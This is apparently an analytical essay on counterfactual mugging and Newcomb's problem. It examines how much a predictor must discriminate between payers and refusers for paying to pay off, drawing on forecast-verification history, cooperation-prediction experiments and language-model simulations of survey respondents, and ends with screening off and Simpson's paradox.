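In the mugging, a payer wins the prize on heads only if Omega has forecast her correctly, and a refuser wins it only if Omega is wrong about her. Before the toss, their average results are

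payers: $5,000 × t − $50

refusers: $5,000 × f

With the comment-reading predictor, payers average $3,950 and refusers average $1,000, even though Omega is wrong about one person in five. Payers average more than refusers whenever $5,000 × (t − f) is more than $50, so t − f must exceed 0.01.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × t, and two-boxers average $1,000,000 × f + $1,000. One-boxers average more when t − f exceeds 0.001.

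If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, its discrimination is twice its accuracy minus one. Its accuracy must then exceed 50.5 percent in the mugging and 50.05 percent in Newcomb's problem. Gardner's readers found the latter figure. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* reached the 1 percent threshold in a different way, by asking how likely it must be that Omega is both right and trustworthy for a commitment to pay to be worthwhile. This is equivalent to assuming a predictor that has a hit rate of 1 percent and never rewards a refuser.

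The philosopher David Lewis had already derived the Newcomb threshold without assuming equal accuracy. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, takes the average of two probabilities: that the prediction is right if the person takes the thousand, and that it is right if she declines it. Declining has the higher expected value, as an evidential decision theorist calculates it, when this average exceeds

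(1 + r) / 2

where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. Since the average is equal to (1 + t − f) / 2, the condition is the same as t − f > r. Lewis's probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, while t and f here are frequencies in a population. He also notes that r may be somewhat larger if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. In the mugging, someone who values $10,000 only 50 times as much as $100 would need a discrimination of two points instead of one.

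Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was. He wanted to show that the dispute arises without an impressive predictor, or any predictor at all, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could support a prediction. A machine that searched the internet for the words "I would pay" and released the million when it found them would qualify. Lewis regarded simulation as the prime example of such a process, and set aside all others with the words "if such there be".

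The commenter who had invoked Rice's theorem objected that success on average is worthless, because Omega must beat chance in the worst case. He described a computing task that takes three logical formulas and requires solving a hard problem about them if they are identical, and doing something trivial otherwise. Three formulas chosen at random are almost never identical, so the task is easy on average despite the hard cases. Omega could similarly do well with most people and fail completely with some. This doesn't affect the thresholds, which compare the average payer with the average refuser, but an unusual person can't assume that the population's hit rate and false-alarm rate apply to her.

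### Strong evidence that hardly anyone has

A high likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee high discrimination. The invented example assumed that most payers had written about Omega, which might be plausible on LessWrong but is implausible anywhere else. Suppose that, in the general public, 0.5 percent of payers and 0.1 percent of refusers have written "I would pay". The likelihood ratio is now 5, so the comment is stronger evidence than before about anyone who wrote it. But the discrimination, t − f, is only 0.4 percentage points. If Omega rewards only those who wrote the comment, it misses almost all payers, so payers lose $25 on average while refusers gain $5.

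Weak evidence that is available for everyone can do better. Suppose Omega assesses people by a feature of their conduct found in 52 percent of payers and 50 percent of refusers. The ratio is only 1.04, so Omega would learn very little about any individual, but the two-point difference is enough to put payers ahead. To forecast ordinary people's choices, Omega therefore needs records that nearly everyone leaves behind, even if each record is only slightly informative.

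### Accuracy without discrimination

People usually describe a predictor by its accuracy, the share of its forecasts that are right. This is enough if the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, as in Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. People choose whether to pay £1,000 to a predictor who may already have given them a cheque for £1,000,000. She is right about 60 percent of the time, whether or not they pay. Her discrimination is therefore 20 points, and payers end up almost £200,000 ahead of non-payers on average.

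Without that added condition, a predictor's accuracy tells us little about how payers and refusers fare. Suppose 95 percent of a population would pay, and Omega predicts "pays" for everyone. Its accuracy is 95 percent, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent, so t − f = 0. Everyone who gets heads wins $10,000, so payers gain nothing from the $100 they pay on tails. They average $4,950, while refusers average $5,000. If Omega instead predicted each group with only 51 percent accuracy, payers would average $2,500 and refusers $2,450.

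The average payoffs depend heavily on which people Omega gets wrong. If Omega makes 50 mistakes among 950 payers and 50 refusers, its accuracy is 95 percent. If all 50 mistakes are about refusers, this is the case just described. If all 50 are about payers, the hit rate is about 94.7 percent and the false-alarm rate is zero, so payers average about $4,687 and refusers get nothing.

The attendance record has the same weakness. If the colleague comes to work on 99.99 percent of days, a forecast that he will come tomorrow is almost certain to be right. But someone who made that forecast every day would never predict an absence.

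Weather forecasters encountered this problem in 1884. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes how Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether there would be a tornado. He was right more than 96 percent of the time. But there were only 51 tornadoes, so he would have scored 98.2 percent by always forecasting no tornado. A correspondent wrote to *Science* that August that an "ignoramus" could average 95 percent this way.

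Finley was nevertheless better than the ignoramus. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of about 55 percent, and gave a false alarm in 72 of the 2,752 cases without a tornado, a rate of under 3 percent. The difference between these two rates is zero for the ignoramus. For Finley, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, puts it at 52 percent and describes it as how well the forecasts could separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases.

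The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed this measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), a response to Finley, and doctors use the same quantity to assess diagnostic tests. He derived it by imagining that an infallible prophet makes some of the forecasts and a man ignorant of the future makes the rest. The comment-reading Omega has the same success rates as a prophet who handles 60 percent of cases and a man who tosses a coin for the other 40 percent. Among payers, the prophet contributes 60 percentage points to the hit rate and the coin contributes 20. Among refusers, the coin contributes 20 points to the false-alarm rate and the prophet contributes none. The ignorant man gives prizes to payers and refusers at the same rate, so any advantage for payers comes from the prophet's share, which is t − f. The prophet is only an arithmetical device, since the actual Omega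 reads the comment in every case.

Peirce's measure is based on how often Omega forecasts correctly among people who would pay and among people who would refuse. One could instead measure how often each forecast comes true. Ebert and Milne reject this second approach for measuring a forecaster's skill, because forecasters should fit their predictions to the world and deserve no credit for how many tornadoes occur. In the mugging, the two approaches can give very different impressions. Suppose only 100 people in 1,000 would pay, and Omega still forecasts "pays" for everyone who wrote the comment. That group includes 80 payers and 180 refusers, so 69 percent of those forecasts are wrong. Yet payers still average $3,950 and refusers $1,000, because t and f haven't changed.

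An Omega that wanted to be right as often as possible would instead make the same forecast for everyone in each population. When only a tenth would pay, even someone with both the comment and the debt history is slightly more likely to refuse, so Omega would forecast refusal for everyone. When 95 percent would pay, the odds of paying start at 19 to 1 and, assuming the evidence is independent, are still about 2.7 to 1 for someone with neither, so Omega would forecast payment for everyone. Its forecasts would have no discrimination, even though it had weighed all its evidence correctly.

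Omega discriminates best if it forecasts "pays" whenever a person's record is more common among payers than among refusers, whatever the base rate. If 95 percent of people would pay, this rule lowers its accuracy from 95 to 80 percent but raises its discrimination from zero to 60 points. Avalanche forecasters face a similar trade-off. One of their methods, which Ebert and Milne discuss, finds the past days that most resemble today and forecasts an avalanche if at least a certain number of them had one. In Swiss and Scottish data, raising that number made the forecasts more accurate overall, but only because the method correctly classified more safe days, and it missed more of the avalanches.

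### Checking a forecast of a choice nobody makes

In Newcomb's problem, anyone can measure t and f by watching enough games, because each player's choice is visible and the contents of the opaque box reveal the forecast. In counterfactual mugging, only the people who get tails can show whether Omega was right.

Omega can nevertheless measure its success rates by writing down a forecast for every person before tossing the coin. When the coin lands tails, it asks for the money and compares the person's response with the forecast. With 1,000 people drawn from the first invented example, about 500 would get tails, and about half of those would pay. Omega would have forecast paying for roughly 200 of the 250 payers and 50 of the 250 refusers. It would therefore estimate t − f at 60 points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

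The same rates apply on heads because the coin is fair. It sorts people into two groups independently of their dispositions, their records and Omega's forecasts. Both groups should therefore contain about the same proportion of payers, and Omega's forecasts should be about equally accurate for each. Medical trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. The method shows how often Omega is right about people who got heads, but not whether it is right about any particular person who did.

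Omega can also use the tails cases to find mistakes in the inference itself. If it has counted overlapping evidence twice, only about 80 percent of the people it considered 89 percent likely to pay will do so, and it can correct its figures. It needs such cases anyway, since the surest way to learn how often payers write "I would pay" is to look at people who actually paid.

The check depends on several conditions:

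- Omega must make its forecasts before the toss. If it waited, it could use one method on tails, where people can check the results, and a cruder one on heads.
- It must ask everyone who gets tails. If it approached only the people it expected to pay, it would never discover how many of the others would have paid too.
- The coin must have no connection with Omega's choice of players.

The last condition came up in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*. The coin need not be physically random. One reader suggested using a distant digit of π, which is as good as a fair coin to anyone who hasn't worked it out. Nesov added that Omega might even know the result in advance, as long as the person considers heads and tails equally likely. Someone replied that Omega must then decide whether to offer the bet without using that knowledge. Otherwise, it could seek out payers when the coin would land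 tails and refusers when it would land heads, and its forecasts on tails would then be no evidence of its forecasts on heads.

A weak predictor also needs a very large sample. Suppose Omega is right 51 percent of the time about both groups, which gives it a discrimination of two points. To be reasonably sure that the true figure is above the one-point threshold, it would need results from about 20,000 payers and 20,000 refusers on tails, and therefore about 80,000 tosses. A reader who planned to try the mugging on his friends guessed that 59 percent of them would pay. He never tried it, but his friends would have been far too few to show whether he was slightly better than chance.

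An outsider who can't see Omega's written forecasts learns much less. She can count how many people pay on tails and how many win the prize on heads, but each person gets only one toss, so she never sees both what someone would pay and whether Omega would reward her. If p is the share who pay on tails, the share who win on heads is

p × t + (1 − p) × f

This single equation has two unknowns, t and f. Suppose half the people pay on tails and half win on heads. Omega might be a perfect predictor, the comment reader, someone who awards prizes by tossing another coin, or someone who rewards only the refusers. All four would produce the same totals, but payers would gain an average of $4,950 with the first and lose an average of $50 with the last.

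If 95 percent pay and 95 percent win, the outsider can infer a hit rate of at least 94.7 percent. But the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, so she can't tell an almost perfect predictor from one that rewards nearly everyone. To find out, she would need to see the forecasts Omega wrote down before the toss, or the records it based them on.

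## How well people's choices can be predicted in practice

Unlike an outsider, researchers who study prediction can see both the forecasts and the choices. The choice they have studied most is whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up money she could have kept, so she is a rough stand-in for someone who would pay Omega. But cooperating benefits another player, whereas paying Omega on tails helps nobody she cares about. Here the hit rate is calculated for cooperators instead of payers, and the false-alarm rate for defectors instead of refusers.

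### What people say they would do

When people say how much they would pay for something, they tend to overstate the amount. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen, Stevens and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies. The median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one.

If everyone exaggerated by the same proportion, Omega could correct for it. Exaggeration is a bigger problem with yes-or-no statements, because some people who say yes will then refuse. In Epley and Dunning's *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), 83 percent of students said they would buy at least one daffodil at an upcoming charity sale, but only 43 percent did. Among 100 such students, even if all 43 buyers had said they would buy, 40 of the 57 non-buyers must have said so too. A predictor that relied on the students' answers would therefore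 have a false-alarm rate of at least 70 percent, and its discrimination could not exceed 30 points. It could be far lower, because these totals don't show which students predicted wrongly.

The students predicted each other better than they predicted themselves. They expected 56 percent of their peers to buy a daffodil. In a prisoner's dilemma, 84 percent expected to cooperate but thought that only 64 percent of others would. Of the actual players, 61 percent did. People apparently have a fair idea of the base rate but don't apply it to themselves. Knowing the base rate would help Omega estimate how many people would pay, but not predict which ones.

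Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found an error in the other direction. Participants stood in front of two cages and falsely believed that five mice were about to receive a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Eighty-four percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of a separate group said they would press it if they were there. A week or two earlier, the participants had also answered a series of written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and their answers didn't predict who would press. A question about the mice themselves might have predicted this better.

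### What strangers learn from a conversation

People can also reveal something about a choice while trying to influence someone who has a stake in it. In *The evolution of one-shot cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) put 99 students who did not know each other into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Before playing, each student predicted what the other two would do.

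About 74 percent of the choices were cooperative. Players whom the students expected to cooperate did so 81 percent of the time, and players whom they expected to defect did so 57 percent of the time. These figures imply that the students forecast cooperation for about 89 percent of the players who cooperated (the hit rate) and about 59 percent of those who defected (the false-alarm rate), so their discrimination was about 30 points. Their forecasts were right about 76 percent of the time, and forecasting cooperation every time would have been right about 74 percent of the time, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of their skill, as with Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts.

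Later experiments found a smaller effect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three new studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of 702 participants and nearly 1,400 forecasts. Participants talked for between 10 and 30 minutes in groups of two to four. The results are expressed as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a cooperator is forecast to cooperate with the odds that a defector is:

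[t / (1 − t)] ÷ [f / (1 − f)] = 2.19

An odds ratio alone doesn't determine discrimination (t − f), which also depends on the false-alarm rate. If that rate was between 50 and 70 percent, discrimination was between 19 points (at 50 percent) and 14 points (at 70 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.34 to 3.57, and its lower end corresponds to discrimination of about six or seven points over the same range of false-alarm rates.

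Results varied considerably between studies. In one new study, the forecasts were no better than chance. In another, where players knew that their decisions would be revealed, the odds ratio was 4. Sparks and colleagues also excluded players who promised to defect. These players' partners always believed them and were always right, so including them would have made the forecasts look more accurate.

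Knowing the other player beforehand made no clear difference. Forecasts between acquaintances were all correct in one study, but only 70 percent were correct in another, where chance would have given 74.5 percent. Both groups of acquaintances were small. The results are also weak evidence about long friendships, since acquaintances in a student laboratory may barely know each other.

The topic of conversation may matter more. In *Defectors cannot be detected during "small talk" with strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), groups of three students chatted without knowing that they would play a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. After chatting, the students couldn't tell who would defect. Among people who watched the conversations on video, those who didn't know about the game came closest to beating chance, but they were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Four gestures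 that other researchers had proposed as signs of defection, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, didn't help identify defectors either. If the same is true of writing, Omega will learn more from one comment about its own game than from years of small talk.

### Promises on television

Laboratory stakes are usually a few dollars, and someone might cooperate for $3 but refuse to hand over $100. Television game shows provide evidence about larger sums. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examined the American show *Friend or Foe*, on which contestants played for amounts from $200 to more than $10,000. Almost half cooperated, and they were no less likely to do so when the stakes were very high. On the British show *Golden Balls*, the final pair each chose whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem,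 van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found that cooperation was surprisingly common for amounts that would usually seem large but looked small compared with the other sums on the show, which they called the "big peanuts" phenomenon. This suggests that $100 might seem trivial to someone who has just heard Omega mention $10,000.

Around half of contestants cooperate, so a predictor gains little from the base rate and needs information that distinguishes one contestant from another. The finalists on *Golden Balls* talked before choosing, and nearly all of them had a reason to sound trustworthy. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classified their statements by whether they promised cooperation explicitly or only implied it, and by whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if you do" adds a condition, and "I'm not the sort of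 person who steals" only implies that the speaker will split.

The researchers expected defectors to prefer statements that they could later interpret as true, because most people dislike lying outright. For example, a contestant who said she wasn't the stealing sort and then stole can tell herself that this was an exception. As predicted, contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

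A predictor that searches only for promises would miss this. Omega should give more weight to "I would pay" than to "I'd pay if I were convinced that Omega was honest", even though Omega is honest and so meets the condition. However, the contestants were speaking minutes before the choice to someone who would suffer if they lied, and few people who comment on a thought experiment expect their comments to hurt anyone.

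### Models built from a person's own words

None of these judges knew much about the person they were judging. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used far more information about each person. An automated interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on social questions. The participants also completed surveys, played five economic games for real money and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The researchers gave each transcript to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and told it to answer as that person would.

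The researchers call the results simulations, but the model works only from a person's transcript and survey answers, so it is a record-reading predictor. The study first appeared in 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers have since repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and the figures below come from that version unless stated otherwise.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers did not give the model a person's answer to the question it was predicting, and they excluded questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview.

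| Basis for the forecast | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a few demographic facts were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most popular answer. The interviews and surveys improved accuracy much more, and together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic predictions and how consistently people answered the same questions themselves. Reports of results like these sometimes divide the model's score by the person's own consistency score. The 85 percent figure often quoted for the first version of the study is such a ratio, and doesn't mean that the model predicted 85 percent of the answers.

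Park and colleagues report that the interview contains the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy fell by less than one point when the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, and by only 2.3 points when they removed 80 percent of each interview. The model's forecasts therefore depended mostly on a modest number of facts, and very little on the person's way of speaking.

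Decision trees predicted 72.6 percent of the answers correctly, almost exactly the language model's score. A decision tree is a standard statistical technique that sorts people by a sequence of simple questions. It doesn't resemble human thought, and nobody would suspect it of being a conscious copy of a person. The researchers trained the trees on the participants' demographic details and other survey answers. The trees had the advantage of learning from about 840 other people's answers to each question, but Omega could have the same advantage if it had played its game often enough.

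Peng, Brucks, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one person and meant to respond as that person would. They built each twin from more than 500 of a person's survey answers and tested the twins on 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's responses and the person's averaged only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the individual.

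One reason was that the twins' answers stayed too close to what the model would have said about anyone. Park and colleagues found the same fault when they forecast people's answers from demographics. Those forecasts matched the answers of a model told nothing about the person 75 percent of the time, and the person's own answers only 61 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, the forecasts matched the uninformed model's answers 64 percent of the time and the person's own 73 percent. Rich records can evidently overcome this fault, but the questions in this test resembled ones already in the records. Peng and colleagues gave their twins a harder task by asking about unfamiliar studies, and a request from Omega would be even less familiar.

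### Costly choices are harder to predict

The economic games show how much of this success carries over from opinions to choices that cost money. It was very little. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64 percent of the participants cooperated. For a yes-or-no choice, the correlation r between forecasts and choices gives the discrimination:

t − f = r × √[s(1 − s)] / √[c(1 − c)]

Here c is the share of people who cooperate and s is the share forecast to cooperate. If the two shares are equal, discrimination equals the correlation. The table below applies the formula to the rates and correlations that Park and colleagues report.

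| Basis for the forecast | Forecast to cooperate | Forecasts that were right | Discrimination (t − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: always forecast cooperation | 100% | 64% | 0 points |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 98% | 63% | 0 points |
| Survey answers | 68% | about 58% | about 6 points |
| Interview | 75% | 60% | about 7 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 70% | about 57% | about 4 points |
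| The person's own choice two weeks apart | about 64% | about 68% | about 31 points |

The last row assumes that people cooperated about as often the second time.

The demographic forecasts were right more often than the interview forecasts but didn't distinguish cooperators from defectors. If people paid Omega as predictably as they cooperated here, payers would average about $300 more than refusers under the interview forecasts, but $50 less under the demographic forecasts.

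With 1,052 people, the margin of error on the seven points is between five and six points, so the true figure could be as low as two. The differences between the three rows based on surveys and interviews are too small to mean much, but the combined record was clearly not much better than either part alone.

Newer language models haven't solved the problem. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised the interview forecasts' accuracy on survey answers from 65.6 to 69.4 percent, but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma from about 64 to 60 percent. The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers and choices. Training reduced the model's average error across the games by making it give nearly everyone the same forecast, which would be useless for rewarding payers.

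Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they will act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the daffodil study, in which most of the students who didn't buy a flower had probably described themselves as buyers. Park's team proposes adding records of behaviour, such as daily computer use. Omega would presumably want such records too, and might learn more from whether a woman repaid her debts than from whether she calls herself generous.

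### Forecasting choices in Newcomb's problem

There is much more evidence about what people choose in Newcomb's problem than about how well anyone can predict their choices. Wolpert and Benford recall that Newcomb, who had worked with Benford, said he would take only the opaque box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" They also quote Nozick's early remark that people seemed to divide almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side silly.

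*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided or not knowing the problem well enough. In the 2009 survey, specialists in decision theory preferred two boxes by more than two to one. A philosopher's specialism is therefore some evidence of her choice, but it would help little in predicting the choices of philosophers in general, because so few specialise in decision theory. Omega could do better by reading what she has published on the problem, though her stated view has not been tested with real money.

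In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people real boxes with smaller prizes. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice. For others, a random device determined what went into the second box. In the first two studies, with about 800 participants, 41 to 45 percent took only the second box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice. With the random device, 15 to 26 percent did, although leaving the dollar could not benefit them under any decision theory.

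Naito and Shirado interpret the increase as a shift towards evidential reasoning. The payoffs make this less straightforward than it sounds. One-boxers average $3 × t and two-boxers average $1 + $3 × f, so taking one box is better news only if

t − f > 1/3

Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing only if the predictor, assumed equally reliable about both groups, is right more than 66.7 percent of the time. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, and in the second study they guessed about 62 or 63 percent on average, so an evidential decision theorist who believed that figure would take both boxes. Some individuals must have guessed higher, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so confidence in the predictor doesn't explain who chose what. Many of the one-boxers may have followed a general feeling that the AI would predict their choice correctly, without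 comparing the average payoffs.

Records of participants' characteristics would not have helped a predictor much. Demographic details, attitudes towards AI and beliefs about free will showed no association with the choice. People who knew more about AI and people more willing to take risks were somewhat more likely to take one box. A predictor that forecast "both" for everyone would have been right 55 to 59 percent of the time, because most people took both boxes, but it would not have distinguished them from the people who took one.

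The supposed AI didn't forecast anything. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and were told after each what the system had predicted, which was always one-boxing for one group and always two-boxing for the other. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last, because people who kept hearing that it had predicted two-boxing increasingly took both boxes.

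Within each group, the system's forecasts did not distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers. But across both groups combined, in the final round, the system had forecast one-boxing for about 63 percent of one-boxers and 43 percent of two-boxers. This 20-point difference arose mainly because the announced forecasts had changed what people did. Omega avoids this complication by not revealing its forecast until the person has chosen.

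A proper test would need a predictor that made a real forecast about each player, and players who were hard enough to predict for its success to be interesting. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sets out the requirements for a concrete version of the problem. The organisers may restrict who takes part, but they mustn't exclude everyone who would make one of the two choices, or everyone inclined to think carefully. Players may have considered the problem beforehand, but they must be free to reconsider it and change their minds once they are in the room. A predictor that only looked up their previous answers would be wrong about anyone who changed their mind. Comparing that predictor's forecasts with the players' choices would show how many people change their minds, and whether one could have predicted it from their records.

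### From a small advantage to near-certainty

In the mugging, payers do better on average than people who refuse once discrimination exceeds one percentage point. In Newcomb's problem, the threshold for one-boxers is a tenth of a point. Predictions by strangers who have talked for half an hour about a prisoner's dilemma easily exceed both thresholds. The interview forecasts probably do too, though the lower end of their range is close to the threshold for the mugging. If Omega could forecast payment about as well as these methods forecast cooperation, being a payer would be profitable on average over a large number of people, even though Omega had no superhuman insight.

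The same forecasts are of little use for predicting what any one person will do. Before reading an interview, a predictor should give a participant a 64 percent chance of cooperating. A forecast of cooperation raises this to about 66 percent, and a forecast of defection lowers it to about 57 percent, so even participants forecast to defect are more likely than not to cooperate. The students in the original conversation experiment did better, but almost one in five of the people they trusted still defected.

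A predictor who is 64 percent sure that someone would cooperate needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 56 to become 99 percent sure. A forecast of cooperation based on the interview has a ratio of 1.1. Reaching 99 percent would take about 41 independent pieces of evidence of that strength, and people's descriptions of themselves are far from independent. Combining the interview and the surveys, which together contained hundreds of answers, did not improve predictions in the prisoner's dilemma.

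People's choices are hard to predict partly because the same person can choose differently on different occasions. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.31 with their own choices two weeks later. If both choices reflect a stable tendency to cooperate, and everything else affecting them is unrelated from one occasion to the next, the correlation between that tendency and either choice is the square root of 0.31, or about 0.56. A predictor that was given each person's exact tendency, and forecast cooperation as often as people cooperated, would be right at most about 80 percent of the time. To do better, it would need information about what was different that day, such as the player's mood or what she expected of her partner.

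Choices about Omega could be more stable than choices in a prisoner's dilemma. A player in a prisoner's dilemma is guessing about a stranger and may guess differently next time, whereas someone who has settled on a decision theory has a reason to give the same answer each time. The model best predicted answers to the survey questions on which people's views were most stable. Omega would probably be most reliable at predicting people who have already made up their minds, and might do only a little better than the base rate for everyone else.

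## Whether your choice is still evidence once the record is fixed

Suppose a woman once wrote "I would pay" on LessWrong, and Omega bases its forecast only on that comment. A month later, she reconsiders whether she would pay. The forecast will be the same whatever she concludes, so it is hard to see how she could learn anything about the forecast from her conclusion.

The reader who suggested guessing from people's comments raised this objection in the 2009 thread under *Counterfactual Mugging*. If Omega simulated a person's thoughts in detail, it has already seen her reach the conclusion she reaches now, so her decision to pay is strong evidence that it predicted she would pay. If Omega has only a comment she wrote, "the only relevant evidence is what you said a month ago". She should then think it equally likely that Omega predicted she would pay whether she pays or refuses, so she should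 refuse and save $100. The reader added that anyone who expected to meet such an Omega would do well to argue online for paying.

The objection matters most to an evidential decision theorist, who cares about what her choice indicates. In the mugging, once she knows that the coin landed tails, she refuses whether or not the objection holds, so the mugging figures below are for someone who decides before the toss whether she will pay on tails. In Newcomb's problem, the objection applies when she chooses.

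### How a record screens off a choice

In symbols, the objection is that

P(forecast | act, record) = P(forecast | record)

The right-hand side is the probability of a particular forecast for someone who knows her record. The left-hand side is its probability for someone who also knows what she will do. If the two are equal, the record *screens off* the act from the forecast, meaning that once she knows the record, she learns nothing more about the forecast from the act. The two must be equal if she knows the rule Omega uses to turn records into forecasts, because everyone with the same record gets the same forecast. They remain equal if Omega tosses a coin in doubtful cases, provided the coin has no connection with her choice.

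Screening off removes the disagreement between CDT and EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories as nearly identical formulas. Both add up the values of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. But for a fact K that the act can't affect, such as Omega's forecast, a causal decision theorist uses its probability, Pr(K), while an evidential decision theorist uses its probability given the act, Pr(K | A). If the record screens off the act, the two probabilities are equal, and the evidential decision theorist takes both boxes too.

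In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but Richard Jeffrey asks in his chapter *Decision* what a smoker should do if she believes Fisher. He supposes she has a 30 percent chance of carrying the bad version of the gene. Carriers have a 90 percent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 percent chance of cancer. For everyone else the figures are 50 percent and 1 percent. Within each group, smoking and cancer are unrelated.

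If she doesn't know which version she has, continuing to smoke is evidence that she is a carrier, so her chance of cancer is 9.3 percent if she continues and 2.5 percent if she quits. Once she knows, her chance is 20 percent if she is a carrier and 1 percent if she isn't, whether or not she quits. In Jeffrey's units of desirability, quitting is 1.8 points better while she is unsure. Once she knows, continuing is better by 4.2 points for a carrier and 4.96 points for a non-carrier, because she enjoys smoking and quitting is no longer evidence about which version she has.

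In the objection to paying Omega, the comment plays the role of the gene. Unlike the gene, the comment needn't influence what someone does a month later. Her character or opinions produced the comment and will also produce her choice. But Omega's forecast depends on her character only through the comment, so once you know the comment, her choice is no further evidence about the forecast.

### Payers lead overall and trail in each group

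The earlier invented example, in which Omega reads only the comment, shows how the objection can be right even though payers do much better than refusers. The table divides the example's 1,000 people by whether they wrote "I would pay" and gives their average results before the toss.

| | Payers | Average for payers | Refusers | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote "I would pay" | 400 | $4,950 | 100 | $5,000 |
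| Didn't write it | 100 | −$50 | 400 | $0 |
| Everyone | 500 | $3,950 | 500 | $1,000 |

Omega gives everyone who wrote the comment an even chance of $10,000, whether or not they would pay, and gives everyone else nothing. Within each group, refusers are $50 ahead, because being willing to pay $100 on tails costs $50 on average. But payers are $2,950 ahead overall, because most payers wrote the comment and most refusers did not.

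Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A hospital that treats the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than another hospital even if it is better at treating both mild and severe cases. A patient who knows how ill she is should compare the hospitals' results for patients like her. Likewise, a woman who knows that she wrote the comment should compare herself with other people who wrote it, and among them the refusers are richer. One-boxers often object that two-boxers would be richer if they were rational, but in her group that objection applies to the payers.

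The reversal alone doesn't settle what she should do. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers also get more money within each group if you group people by Omega's prediction. This is the causal decision theorist's usual argument, and it applies as much to a perfect simulator as to a predictor that reads comments. It doesn't persuade an evidential decision theorist, because she doesn't know which of those groups she is in. Grouping people by the comment is different because she may well know whether she wrote it.

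### Does Omega respond to the decision itself?

Someone in the thread answered the objection by saying that Omega's actions "depend only on your decision", and not on the thoughts or the algorithm that led to it. On this view, Omega rewards the person if she would pay and not otherwise, so it is pointless to ask what led to her decision.

That fairly describes the Omega in Nesov's post, but not an Omega that reads only comments. That Omega makes the same forecast for everyone who wrote "I would pay", although 400 of them decided to pay and 100 decided to refuse.

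The reply becomes more plausible as the record becomes more detailed. Suppose the record is so detailed that, of every 1,000 people who share it, 999 would pay and one would refuse. The refuser is still $50 ahead of the others, so the argument for refusing still holds, although almost nobody with that record acts on it. If the record were so complete that everyone who shared it made the same decision, there would be no such refuser. Omega would then respond to the decision, in the sense that people who decided differently would always get different forecasts. But someone who knew her own complete record and what it implied would also know what she was going to do. The advice to refuse would be useless to anyone whose record guaranteed that she would pay.

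Nobody's online comments come close to this. For most people, the practical question is how much they know about their records and how Omega uses them.

### What she knows about the record and the rule

If she knows both her record and Omega's rule, she can work out the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, this amounts to seeing inside the opaque box, so she takes both boxes whether she follows CDT or EDT.

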